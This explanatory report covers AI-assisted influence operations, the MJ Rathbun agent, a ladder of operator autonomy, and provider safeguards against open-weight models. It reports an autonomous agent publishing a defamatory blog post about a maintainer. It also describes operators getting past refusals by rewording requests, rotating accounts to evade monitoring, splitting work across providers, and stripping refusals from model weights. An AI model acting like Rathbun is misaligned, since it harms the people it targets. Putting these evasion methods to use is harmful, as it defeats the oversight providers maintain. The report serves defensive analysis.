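Meta didn't rate the Iranian meme network. Its followers suggest that it reached people outside its own accounts on Instagram, which would put it in at least Category Two. If it also found real audiences on X or TikTok, it would be in Category Three. Persuading news outlets to work with it would have put it in Category Four. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, the operators sent direct messages to news outlets and prominent politicians to propose joint posts, but none of these attempts succeeded.

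### What the audience figures mean

A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the network's engagement was "meaningful but limited", and the company estimated its reach as "moderate". That is a good result for a state-backed campaign, since most reach hardly anyone. But a follower count doesn't show how many people saw a particular post, and some of the followers may have been fake.

The network did much better than another Iranian operation that Meta had disclosed in March. That operation used about 300 accounts and pages, and its characters, including a political scientist and a satirical cartoonist, had detailed life stories. According to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), about 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram characters, and real users barely engaged with them. The meme network had nearly twice as many followers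 with about an eighth as many accounts, perhaps because Americans prefer memes to political opinions from fictional characters.

A Russian network in Meta's report developed its characters more carefully but did even worse. It invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, with an index of national sovereignty, research papers, and analysts who appeared in AI-generated videos. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising and ended up with roughly 200 followers for its Facebook Pages and 200 on Instagram, or at least $16 per follower.

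### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were an obvious occasion to use agents. Less than three weeks before the vote, Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that officials and researchers feared foreign governments would use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan campaigns against the midterms. It wasn't clear that any government was doing so. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections.

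The best documented incident occurred on October 20, when a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

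The video had about ten times as many viewers in one day as the Iranian meme network had followers. The group did not need an agent for this, only a convincing fake, a close race and people willing to share it.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to users who asked about it. This was the new element in the campaign, though the Russian group may not have planned it. Others apparently do try to influence chatbots deliberately. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in 14 states that researchers believe was built for this purpose.

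Campaigns of this kind make the audience figures harder to interpret, because a fake news site that no person visits may still be working well if its purpose is to supply a chatbot with answers. The French agency had designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so its customers may have got more for their money than the lack of human engagement suggests. The Breakout Scale predates such chatbots and has no category for claims that spread through their answers.

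There is so far no well-documented case of agents running a campaign against the midterms. The nearest candidate is the Iranian meme network, which posted anti-Republican material to Americans earlier in the election year. Meta had removed it by August.

### Did any of this change people's minds?

None of these cases includes a measurement of opinion before and after, so DiResta's doubt about whether better and more plentiful propaganda moves public opinion still stands. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2024 elections published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several reasons for the same doubt. Persuading large numbers of people is hard, and so is reaching the ones a campaign wants to persuade. Tailoring messages to individuals has worked less well in political campaigns than its reputation suggests. People's votes depend far more on their circumstances, culture and personality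 than on AI-written text.

Cheaper content does little to overcome most of these obstacles, but an agent might help with the second one by finding the right people and talking to them. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. The impersonated activist's case most resembles those conversations, and his contacts had an added reason to listen because they thought they were talking to someone they knew. That operation had a low Breakout rating, but it may have had more effect on each person it reached than the meme accounts had on their followers. Anthropic has no data on whether it did.

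Recorded Future (2026), an intelligence company, is more confident about AI's effect. In July it judged that AI had almost certainly increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iran's operations, which include hacking, and had expanded the reach of its information campaigns. The increases in speed and scale are easy to believe, and greater reach is plausible given the meme network's followers. But neither shows that the campaigns changed their audience's opinions.

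A campaign may not need to change opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both words to see how much of the conversation the story had taken over.

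On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that this can matter as much as persuasion, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. The figure presumably includes posts that debunked the stories, since a post debunking the Cartier story would also have mentioned Cartier. The researchers also picked stories that were already well documented, which were probably among the more successful. The campaign shows what an influence operation can achieve, but it relied on human influencers to bring the stories to receptive audiences, so it doesn't show that agents have achieved the same.

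A serious objection to taking comfort from these weak results is that investigators can describe only the campaigns they find, which may be the less successful ones. Suppose 100 campaigns are running and 10 reach a large audience. If investigators catch 60 of the 90 failures but only 2 of the 10 successes, about 3% of the known campaigns will have succeeded, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

The bias could also run the other way, because campaigns that reach more people are more likely to be noticed. If investigators caught 8 of the 10 successes and 30 of the failures, 21% of the known campaigns would be successes, and the public would think campaigns succeed about twice as often as they do. Meta's cases could be biased in either direction. Anthropic's almost certainly make campaigns look weaker than they would have been, since it stopped several before they had time to build an audience.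 Anthropic also sees only operators who use Claude, so its records omit those who run open-weight models privately.

Detection may also be getting worse. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the US government and its state and industry partners weakened before the midterms. The public record contains few agent-run campaigns, but this is therefore weaker evidence that they are rare than it would have been a few years ago.

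The Clemson researchers' method partly avoids this problem because they need to know the story but not the accounts spreading it. If hundreds of undetected agents had been pushing the Cartier story, their posts would still have contained the word "Cartier". The method wouldn't work for a campaign that spread no distinctive story and only made an existing opinion look more popular, as the invented mothers do for baby food.

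## How far the operator stands from each action

US officials said AI agents did nearly all of the work in Iran's meme campaign, while Meta wrote about "operators". The word "autonomous" doesn't help settle who is right, because people use it for very different arrangements. Operators can say that an AI runs their account whether they read every post or wrote a persona file months ago and haven't looked since.

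A more useful measure is the *degrees of separation*, the number of decisions that software or other people made between the operator's last instruction and the post. If the museum's director dictates a post and publishes it, there are none. If the director asks for something about the old tannery, the agent chooses the angle, the wording and the time, which makes three. The exact number is a little arbitrary, because "the wording" could be split into smaller decisions, but it is usually clear which of two posts is further from the operator.

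### A ladder of separation

| Rung | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the post | Someone types a press release and schedules it for nine |
| 2 | Approves each post | Truth Terminal |
| 3 | Approves batches | The museum's director skims the week's 35 posts on Monday |
| 4 | Sets topics | The Bangladeshi fake news operation |
| 5 | Sets only a goal | Gemini 3.1 Pro in AI Village, with its target of followers |
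| 6 | Sets only a persona, then leaves | An agent left to chat on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents |
| 7 | Runs an agent that rewrites its own instructions or directs other agents | MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a programmer |

The biggest step is from rung 3 to rung 4, because from rung 4 on, nobody reads the text before it is published. Even at rung 3, the director can read next week's posts on Monday but not next week's replies, because the comments they will answer haven't been written yet.

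A rung describes an action, so one account can be on several rungs. AI Village staff had to approve Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages to strangers but not its messages to other AIs, so the agent was on rung 2 for some of its work and rung 5 for the rest.

The top rung includes agents that edit their own persona files and agents that direct other agents. An agent that edits its own persona file can drift from what the operator wrote, and after a month the operator may not know what the instructions are. An agent that directs others increases the number of decisions being made. The manager in the IO Factory simulation sent guidance to 1,000 accounts, and a person who instructed only the manager would have been at least two steps from every post.

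### How the ladder compares with a published scale

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and for AI agents it adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Feng and colleagues named each level after the user's role. (Their "operator" is a user who stays in charge throughout, whereas here the word means whoever set the agent up, however little they do afterwards.)

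| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user leads, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

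Per-action approval belongs in level 1, despite sounding like level 4, because a level 1 agent may suggest actions but can't carry them out until the user agrees. Truth Terminal's tweets are therefore low on both scales, at level 1 and on rung 2. Higher up, the scales can diverge, because Feng and colleagues grade how much the user is involved while the agent works, while the ladder measures how much the operator left undecided. A script can therefore score high on their scale and low on the ladder. The Bangladeshi operator's program queued a month of videos without consulting anyone, which is close to level 5, but it is only on rung 4 because the operator had already settled the political line, the format and the schedule.

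Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent. That makes sense for software design, but it means an agent whose every post needs another agent's approval could be at level 1 with no person involved.

Autonomy can be treated as something developers design, separately from how capable the agent is. On social media, the operator can easily change that design. For example, if an agent is built to ask for advice, a tired operator can tell it to stop asking.

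### Firms, resellers and platforms in between

Other people, as well as software, can come between a person and a post. In the French case, a customer presumably told the agency which side of a conflict to favor. Someone at the agency then had to choose the sites and set up the instructions, Claude wrote the articles, and other accounts spread them. The customer may never have heard of Claude. In the Malaysian election case, the firm built the platform and whoever used the dashboard set the targets.

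These arrangements split the operator's job. The customer supplies the aim, and the firm sets up the accounts and can stop them. If the accounts turn out to be fake, the customer can say, perhaps truthfully, that they ordered only publicity, and the firm can say that the opinions were the customer's.

The platform may also be a layer between the operator and an agent's actions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how this worked on Moltbook, where most agents ran on OpenClaw. Owners installed a set of instructions from Moltbook that made their agents fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and follow it, which in effect let an outside party instruct the agents. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March 2026, the number of posts per day halved without owners having to do anything. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had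 no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step on the checklist.

### Three measures of separation

An outsider who wants to place an action on the ladder can ask for three things:

- **Human inputs per published action.** The museum's agent publishes 35 posts and replies a day. If the director sends it one message a week, that is one input for every 245 actions, or 0.004. For Truth Terminal's tweets it is at least 1.
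- **Time since the last input.** This is how long the agent had been running on its own when it acted.
- **How specifically the instruction named the action.** It may have dictated the wording, named a topic or target, named only a kind of action such as "write blog posts", or not mentioned anything of the sort.

Anthropic has published figures close to the first two for Claude Code. Its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. Anthropic can measure this because Claude Code is its own product. When another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic can't tell whether a person reviews the results afterwards.

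Each measure can mislead when used alone. The first counts "carry on" the same as "delete that at once". It is also an average, so a director who approves 244 pictures of the tannery and misses one libel would look attentive. The third is the hardest to fake, but it requires the actual instructions, which operators rarely publish, though in one case an operator did.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to make a small speed improvement to the programming library matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request. It addressed a problem labeled "Good first issue", which was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

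The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) records that it answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words it had published about Shambaugh, and added "Judge the code, not the coder". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained in the post that he had closed the request "Not because it was wrong". It also accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and got some facts wrong. The agent later published an apology, then went on offering code to other projects and blogging about how that went.

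In a follow-up to his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into that period.

The operator then came forward anonymously, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The statement appears in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's post about it. The operator called the agent "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

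The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and manage its own reminders. The agent was also to blog often about its work, which saved the operator from having to read messages from it. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

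In that last reply, the operator moved the agent up the ladder by telling it to stop consulting them.

The persona file was short and in plain English. It opened with "Your [sic] a scientific programming God!" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", support free speech and not stand down when right. Shambaugh points out that it contained no jailbreak, the elaborate trickery people use to get around a model's training. It even included a rule that the agent broke, "Don't be an asshole".

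The operator says they responded to news of the angry reaction with only one piece of guidance, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

### Did somebody tell it to attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

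The evidence against the last possibility is strong. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break, which few people do. It researched Shambaugh and produced posts of about a thousand words too quickly for someone working by hand, and the prose had the usual marks of AI writing. The operator's own statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes, a wandering structure and a different kind of apostrophe.

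But almost none of this helps distinguish the first two possibilities. If the operator had typed "write something nasty about him" in the eighth hour, the agent would still have worked through the night, written quickly and used the same apostrophes. Willison made much the same point at the time, saying that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but that someone could also easily prompt one to do it.

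The evidence on whether the agent acted alone is thinner. In favor, the operator denies having ordered or read the post, the agent attacked nobody else, its persona file makes the behavior unsurprising, and nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor code change would become famous. Against this, the operator is anonymous, waited days to come forward, had good reason to play down their part, and could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists. The denial also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

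The agent's comments do little to show how involved its operator was. In one, it mentioned guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh advises against relying on what the agent says, and the behavior of AI Village's agents provides many reasons to agree.

Odds of nearly four to one for the agent acting alone seem reasonable, perhaps a little high. Here are the three measures for the attack under each account:

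| Measure | If the operator's account is true | If the operator ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human inputs for this post | None | At least one |
| Time since the last input | Unknown; about eight hours if a message started the session | Possibly minutes |
| What the instructions named | Blogging about its work and its dealings on GitHub | The target, and probably the tone |
| What the public could see | The same 59 hours of activity | The same 59 hours of activity |

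Even by the operator's own account, the instructions were fairly close to a request for what the agent did. An agent that must blog about its dealings on GitHub will sooner or later blog about a rejection. The operator didn't choose Shambaugh or the insults, but had asked for this kind of post and had arranged not to read it before it was published.

The operator may not have written all of the persona file, which makes their distance from the agent's actions harder to measure. The file included an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up ideas there. The misspelled lines look human, while others look like AI writing. Shambaugh's best guess is that the file is a mixture of human and AI writing.

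None of the three measures covers the six days. Once the operator knew about the attack, leaving the agent running was a human decision, whether a person or the agent chose to attack.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook raised the same question on a much larger scale. It opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post, and within days agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) adds that one researcher had shown a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

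Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate what the agents did from what their owners told them to do. Li's idea was that an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

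CoV = σ / μ

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are about 0.7 and 5.2. Dividing each by the average gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18 for the first agent and 1.3 for the second. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running by itself, values above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as unclear.

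The first version of the study, dated February 7, covered 22,020 agents. Five days later Li released a second version with more data. It used only the timing of posts, leaving out comments, and required at least five posts per agent instead of three.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Agents with enough posts to classify | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
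| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (CoV above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The study found that 54% of the agents it could classify posted irregularly, but more than four fifths of all the agents had posted too little to classify. People have already misquoted these numbers, including Shambaugh, who cites the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans masquerading as bots.

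Li also looked for the first agent to mention each of six viral topics. None was clearly autonomous. In the first version, three of these agents had irregular timing, one was in between, and two had posted too little to tell.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six agents had a timing score. If 26.5% of classifiable agents are regular, four agents picked at random would include no regular ones 29% of the time (0.735⁴), or 51% of the time using the second version's figure of 15.3%. So the finding is about what one would expect if timing were unrelated to who started a craze. Also, the first agent to use a keyword such as "existence" may not be the one that made the subject popular.

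### What irregular timing can and can't show

An agent can post irregularly without human involvement, because it may wake on a perfect schedule but decide each time whether it has anything to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one wake-up in five therefore has a CoV of 0.89, and it would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous.

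Moltbook's shutdown causes a more serious problem, because it can make a regular agent look irregular. The forum went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and every agent then needed new login credentials. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times, with the shutdown partway through, would have 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 48. Its CoV would be 1.6, so Li's method would classify it as under human influence. Li describes discarding gaps of under a second but no correction for the shutdown. Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment that supports the method, because 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But agents that came straight back had probably been active before the shutdown, so many of them would have had this long gap in their records, which could explain much of the 87.7%.

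The second version also contradicts itself. In one passage the regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage, but in another they needed no attention and resumed before the humans did. The 36.9% is also left over from the first version, and the matching figure in the second is 54.8%.

Other support weakened as the dataset grew. In the first version, irregular agents were more likely to post promotional material and to belong to owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers. In the second, timing had no significant link to either the agents' content or their owners' accounts. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. The same result would also be expected if timing were a poor guide to human involvement of any kind.

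*Form Without Function* offers the clearest counterexample. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of its 40-day study, 99 were irregular. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. These figures include comments, which Li's second version left out, so they don't directly refute its results, but they show that software working in bursts can look very irregular.

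Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. A person could write 50 posts and have a script publish one every four hours. The CoV would be almost zero, so the method would count the account as autonomous even though a person controlled everything it posted. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a schedule, and that there were no posts of known origin to test the method on.

In *Behind the Prompt* (2026), Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues argue that no method can determine from the outside whether an agent made a single post on its own, because its owner could have produced the same post with a private instruction. Speed is a partial exception. An agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have typed an instruction probably acted alone, but a slow response proves nothing. Speed wouldn't have settled the Rathbun case, because a person can type "write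 something nasty about him" in a few seconds.

### Two opposite mistakes

Moltbook's admirers credited agents with things that people may well have done. Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity". Li's timing method is too unreliable to prove him wrong, but there is other evidence of human involvement. The security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Many agents wrote touchingly about "my human", but Li traced that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

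The opposite mistake is to excuse a person because an agent did it. MJ Rathbun argued for this in a GitHub comment, saying that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". This seems backwards. The operator had given an agent a blog, a combative persona and no reviewer, and could have foreseen something like the attack on Shambaugh, even if not that specific attack. Legal liability is a separate question. Excusing operators for what they didn't monitor would also give them a reason not to monitor their agents.

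*When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of Moltbook, leans toward the opposite view and describes an agent as a "programmable persona" whose creator determines what it believes and which topics it takes up. This description usefully counters talk of the singularity, and it fits an operator who writes a detailed persona file and checks on it. It fits less well when the agent can edit the file and the operator can't tell who wrote much of it.

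Both mistakes begin with somebody believing that the agent did it by itself. An owner who wants attention has a reason to claim this, because a religion founded by software is more newsworthy than one founded by a programmer, and so does an operator who wants to avoid blame. The claim therefore deserves some suspicion, and checking it requires a dated record of what the operator sent and how the instructions changed. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked for such a record, the history of the persona file, but the operator shared only one version of the file.

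## Provider safeguards and what open-weight models lack

The provider of a closed model already holds much of the record that Shambaugh wanted from MJ Rathbun's operator. An agent's persona file, goal and notes go into the prompt at every wake-up, so they reach the provider dozens of times a day. If the baby food company gave each of its two hundred agents a file that began "You are a mother of two", the provider could notice that the files were alike before any parent had read a comment. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the company would see the files.

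*Provider safeguards* are the protections a company maintains around a model it offers. Most depend on the company seeing what its customers send.

### What protects a model offered as a service

Trained refusals are the only safeguard inside the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and it then tends to decline similar ones. The provider applies the other safeguards outside the model. It sets usage rules for customers; Anthropic's rules, for example, prohibit coordinated inauthentic behavior. It runs classifiers, which are separate programs that check prompts and replies and block some of them. It also monitors activity across sessions for patterns that a single request wouldn't reveal, such as the same talking points in hundreds of conversations. A provider that finds a campaign can ban the accounts and share its findings with other companies.

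| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model rented from a hosting company | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the customer picks an altered version | Until the operator alters the model or downloads an altered copy |
| Usage rules | Yes | The host's terms and the model's license | Perhaps a license, but nobody can see a breach |
| Classifiers | Yes | If the host runs them | If the operator installs them |
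| Monitoring across sessions | Yes | If the host does it | None from outside |
| Account bans | Yes | The host can drop a customer | There is no account to ban |
| Sharing of findings | Yes | If the host finds anything | No provider has anything to share |

Users can't always tell whether the model or the provider's filter stopped a response. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) sent 200 prompts based on factual claims critical of China to Kimi K3 as part of *InfoOps Bench*, a test of whether models will write state propaganda. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the model, blocked 55 with a filter on its own service. A customer would see only that Kimi K3 had failed to answer. But Moonshot has also published the model's weights, and a downloaded copy doesn't include the filter.

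The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people who use it will rent access from a hosting company. That company could run every safeguard in the table, but the model's developer can't make sure that it does.

### Why refusals come off and copies can't be recalled

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, which Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares to knobs and dials. Training a model to refuse requests adjusts some of those numbers, and anyone with the file can adjust them again. Refusal is also fairly separate from the model's other abilities, so people can suppress it and keep most of the rest, although Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that models altered this way sometimes perform worse.

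An operator doesn't need to know how to do this, because other people publish models they have already altered. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall their copies. The provider of a closed model can cut off everyone's access, because the model runs only on computers the provider controls. Taking down an open-weight model's download page only prevents new downloads from that page. Existing copies run without contacting the developer, and their owners can pass them on. The operator of an agent running on an open-weight model, or whoever owns the machine it runs on, can still switch the agent off, but the company that trained the model can't.

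CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, used uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. Meta could still remove CopyCop's posts from Facebook, but it couldn't revoke the network's access to the model.

### How often models refuse this kind of work

Stripping a model of its safeguards is worthwhile only if it would otherwise refuse. Quelle and colleagues test how often models refuse to write propaganda. Each week they collect about a million articles and posts from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software picks out claims that would do harm if people believed them, and the researchers score models only on claims that a fact-check hasn't found to be true. They ask each model in four ways to write a post supporting each claim. The simplest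 prompt requests a social media post, while the most manipulative ones cast the model as a news influencer or a campaigner.

A model counts as complying if its post repeats the claim or makes it worse, and as not complying if it refuses or removes the harmful part. The last column below comes from a separate check with harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Summer Olympics.

| Model | Weights | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with harmless claims |
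|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 61.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 63.8% | 98% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 90.7% | 96% |

The nine open-weight models in the test complied 71% of the time on average, and the eight closed models 39%. But the groups overlap a good deal. Kimi K3 complied less often than any model from OpenAI or Google, and both of Google's Gemini models complied about two thirds of the time. A propagandist can therefore find a model that often complies, possibly even a closed one, without having to modify it.

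The open-weight models might comply more often when run on a private machine. Quelle and colleagues reached every model through an online service, so they couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from the provider's filter. They also tested only in English, and models often have weaker safeguards in other languages.

The Ministral models, small models from the French company Mistral, also made the claim worse in more than 60% of their responses. In an earlier run, one of them added an unrequested line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that wasn't in the original. This is a risk for honest operators too, since a model that embellishes propaganda may well embellish harmless posts, such as one about the history of a tannery.

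Models refuse far less after modification. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, gave five open-weight models 110 harmful prompts on subjects such as phishing and chemical weapons. The models complied with 5.8% of the prompts before modification and 98.0% after. In the Combating Terrorism Center article, two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) included election disinformation among its tests and reported a "complete safety inversion" in modified models.

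Models often refuse fewer requests for influence work, though, so removing their refusals makes less difference. GLM 5.2 already complied with 75.6% of the state-linked claims, so stripping it could add at most 24 percentage points. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research center, found a similar pattern in older tests comparing one stripped model with seven ordinary ones from 2025. The stripped model complied with 80% of misinformation prompts, only slightly more than the unmodified DeepSeek-R1 (74%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (71%). It complied with 74.5% of prompts for other harmful content, compared with 30.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5% for Gemini.

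The report doesn't name the model that had its safeguards removed, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison. The testers also used tricks to get around refusals, which raised the scores of the models that still had their safeguards. Still, the pattern makes sense, because developers train models hard to refuse help with weapons, whereas a request for a political post usually looks ordinary.

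### How provider safeguards leak

Operators in the campaigns that Anthropic caught often got past refusals just by changing the wording. When the Malaysian platform's operator asked for help with a dossier of made-up allegations, Claude identified it as material for political defamation and refused. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In a related case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user simply told it to drop the caveats, which suggests that an employee of a Russian state outlet would have had an even easier time.

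The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to quoting anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected somebody, though the propaganda continued. The same operator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave that criterion a neutral label and went on scoring.

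Rewording works because a model has to judge a request from its text, which the operator writes. In the terrorism tests, changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, though the technical content was the same. An influence operator has an easier job, because a post praising an energy minister looks the same whether it comes from one real admirer or fifty fake accounts.

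Monitoring across sessions can catch misuse that refusals miss, but only if the provider can tell which sessions belong together. The Bangladeshi fake news operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The known output comes to at least 100 batches, or between three and four per account. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had a 2% chance of catching each batch. If all 100 came from one account, Anthropic would have an 87% chance of catching that account, and a ban would cut the operator off. With the batches spread over 29 accounts, the chance of catching at least one account would still be 87%, but the operator would lose only two on average and could keep using the other 27 unless Anthropic linked them to the same operator. Anthropic eventually did, and it expects the operator to return with new accounts.

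Detection can also take months. Anthropic's report covers campaigns it disrupted from December 2025 onward, but the French agency's sites published their near-identical articles about Congo on September 11, 2025, at least eleven weeks earlier. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, spread made-up claims about Moldova's president before the September 28 election. Unless the editor did that work without Claude, Anthropic closed the account at least two months after the election those claims might have affected.

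However, operators reveal a lot about themselves to the provider. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but they then told Claude where they worked. The campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude the same mission statement in hundreds of sessions. Agents make this kind of exposure routine because they have to reread their instructions to work.

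Companies close some of the gaps by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweet operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a banned user who had returned to its service. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group revealed the campaign in the Central African Republic. The other seven cases in Anthropic's report started with its own detection systems or investigations. OpenAI also publishes its findings, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists four covert influence operations.

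But a company can share only what it has noticed. Shambaugh reported that MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several providers, so none of them saw everything. One provider might have seen some code, another a rejected request, and a third a request for an angry blog post. None of these on its own would justify warning the others. An operator could split an agent's work this way to hide it or to save money, and either way it would be harder to monitor.

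### What a lag of a few months changes

Closed models are still more capable than open-weight ones, so an operator who avoids provider safeguards by using an open-weight model gives up some capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its page *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months and reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a good home computer catch up with the best closed ones within a year.

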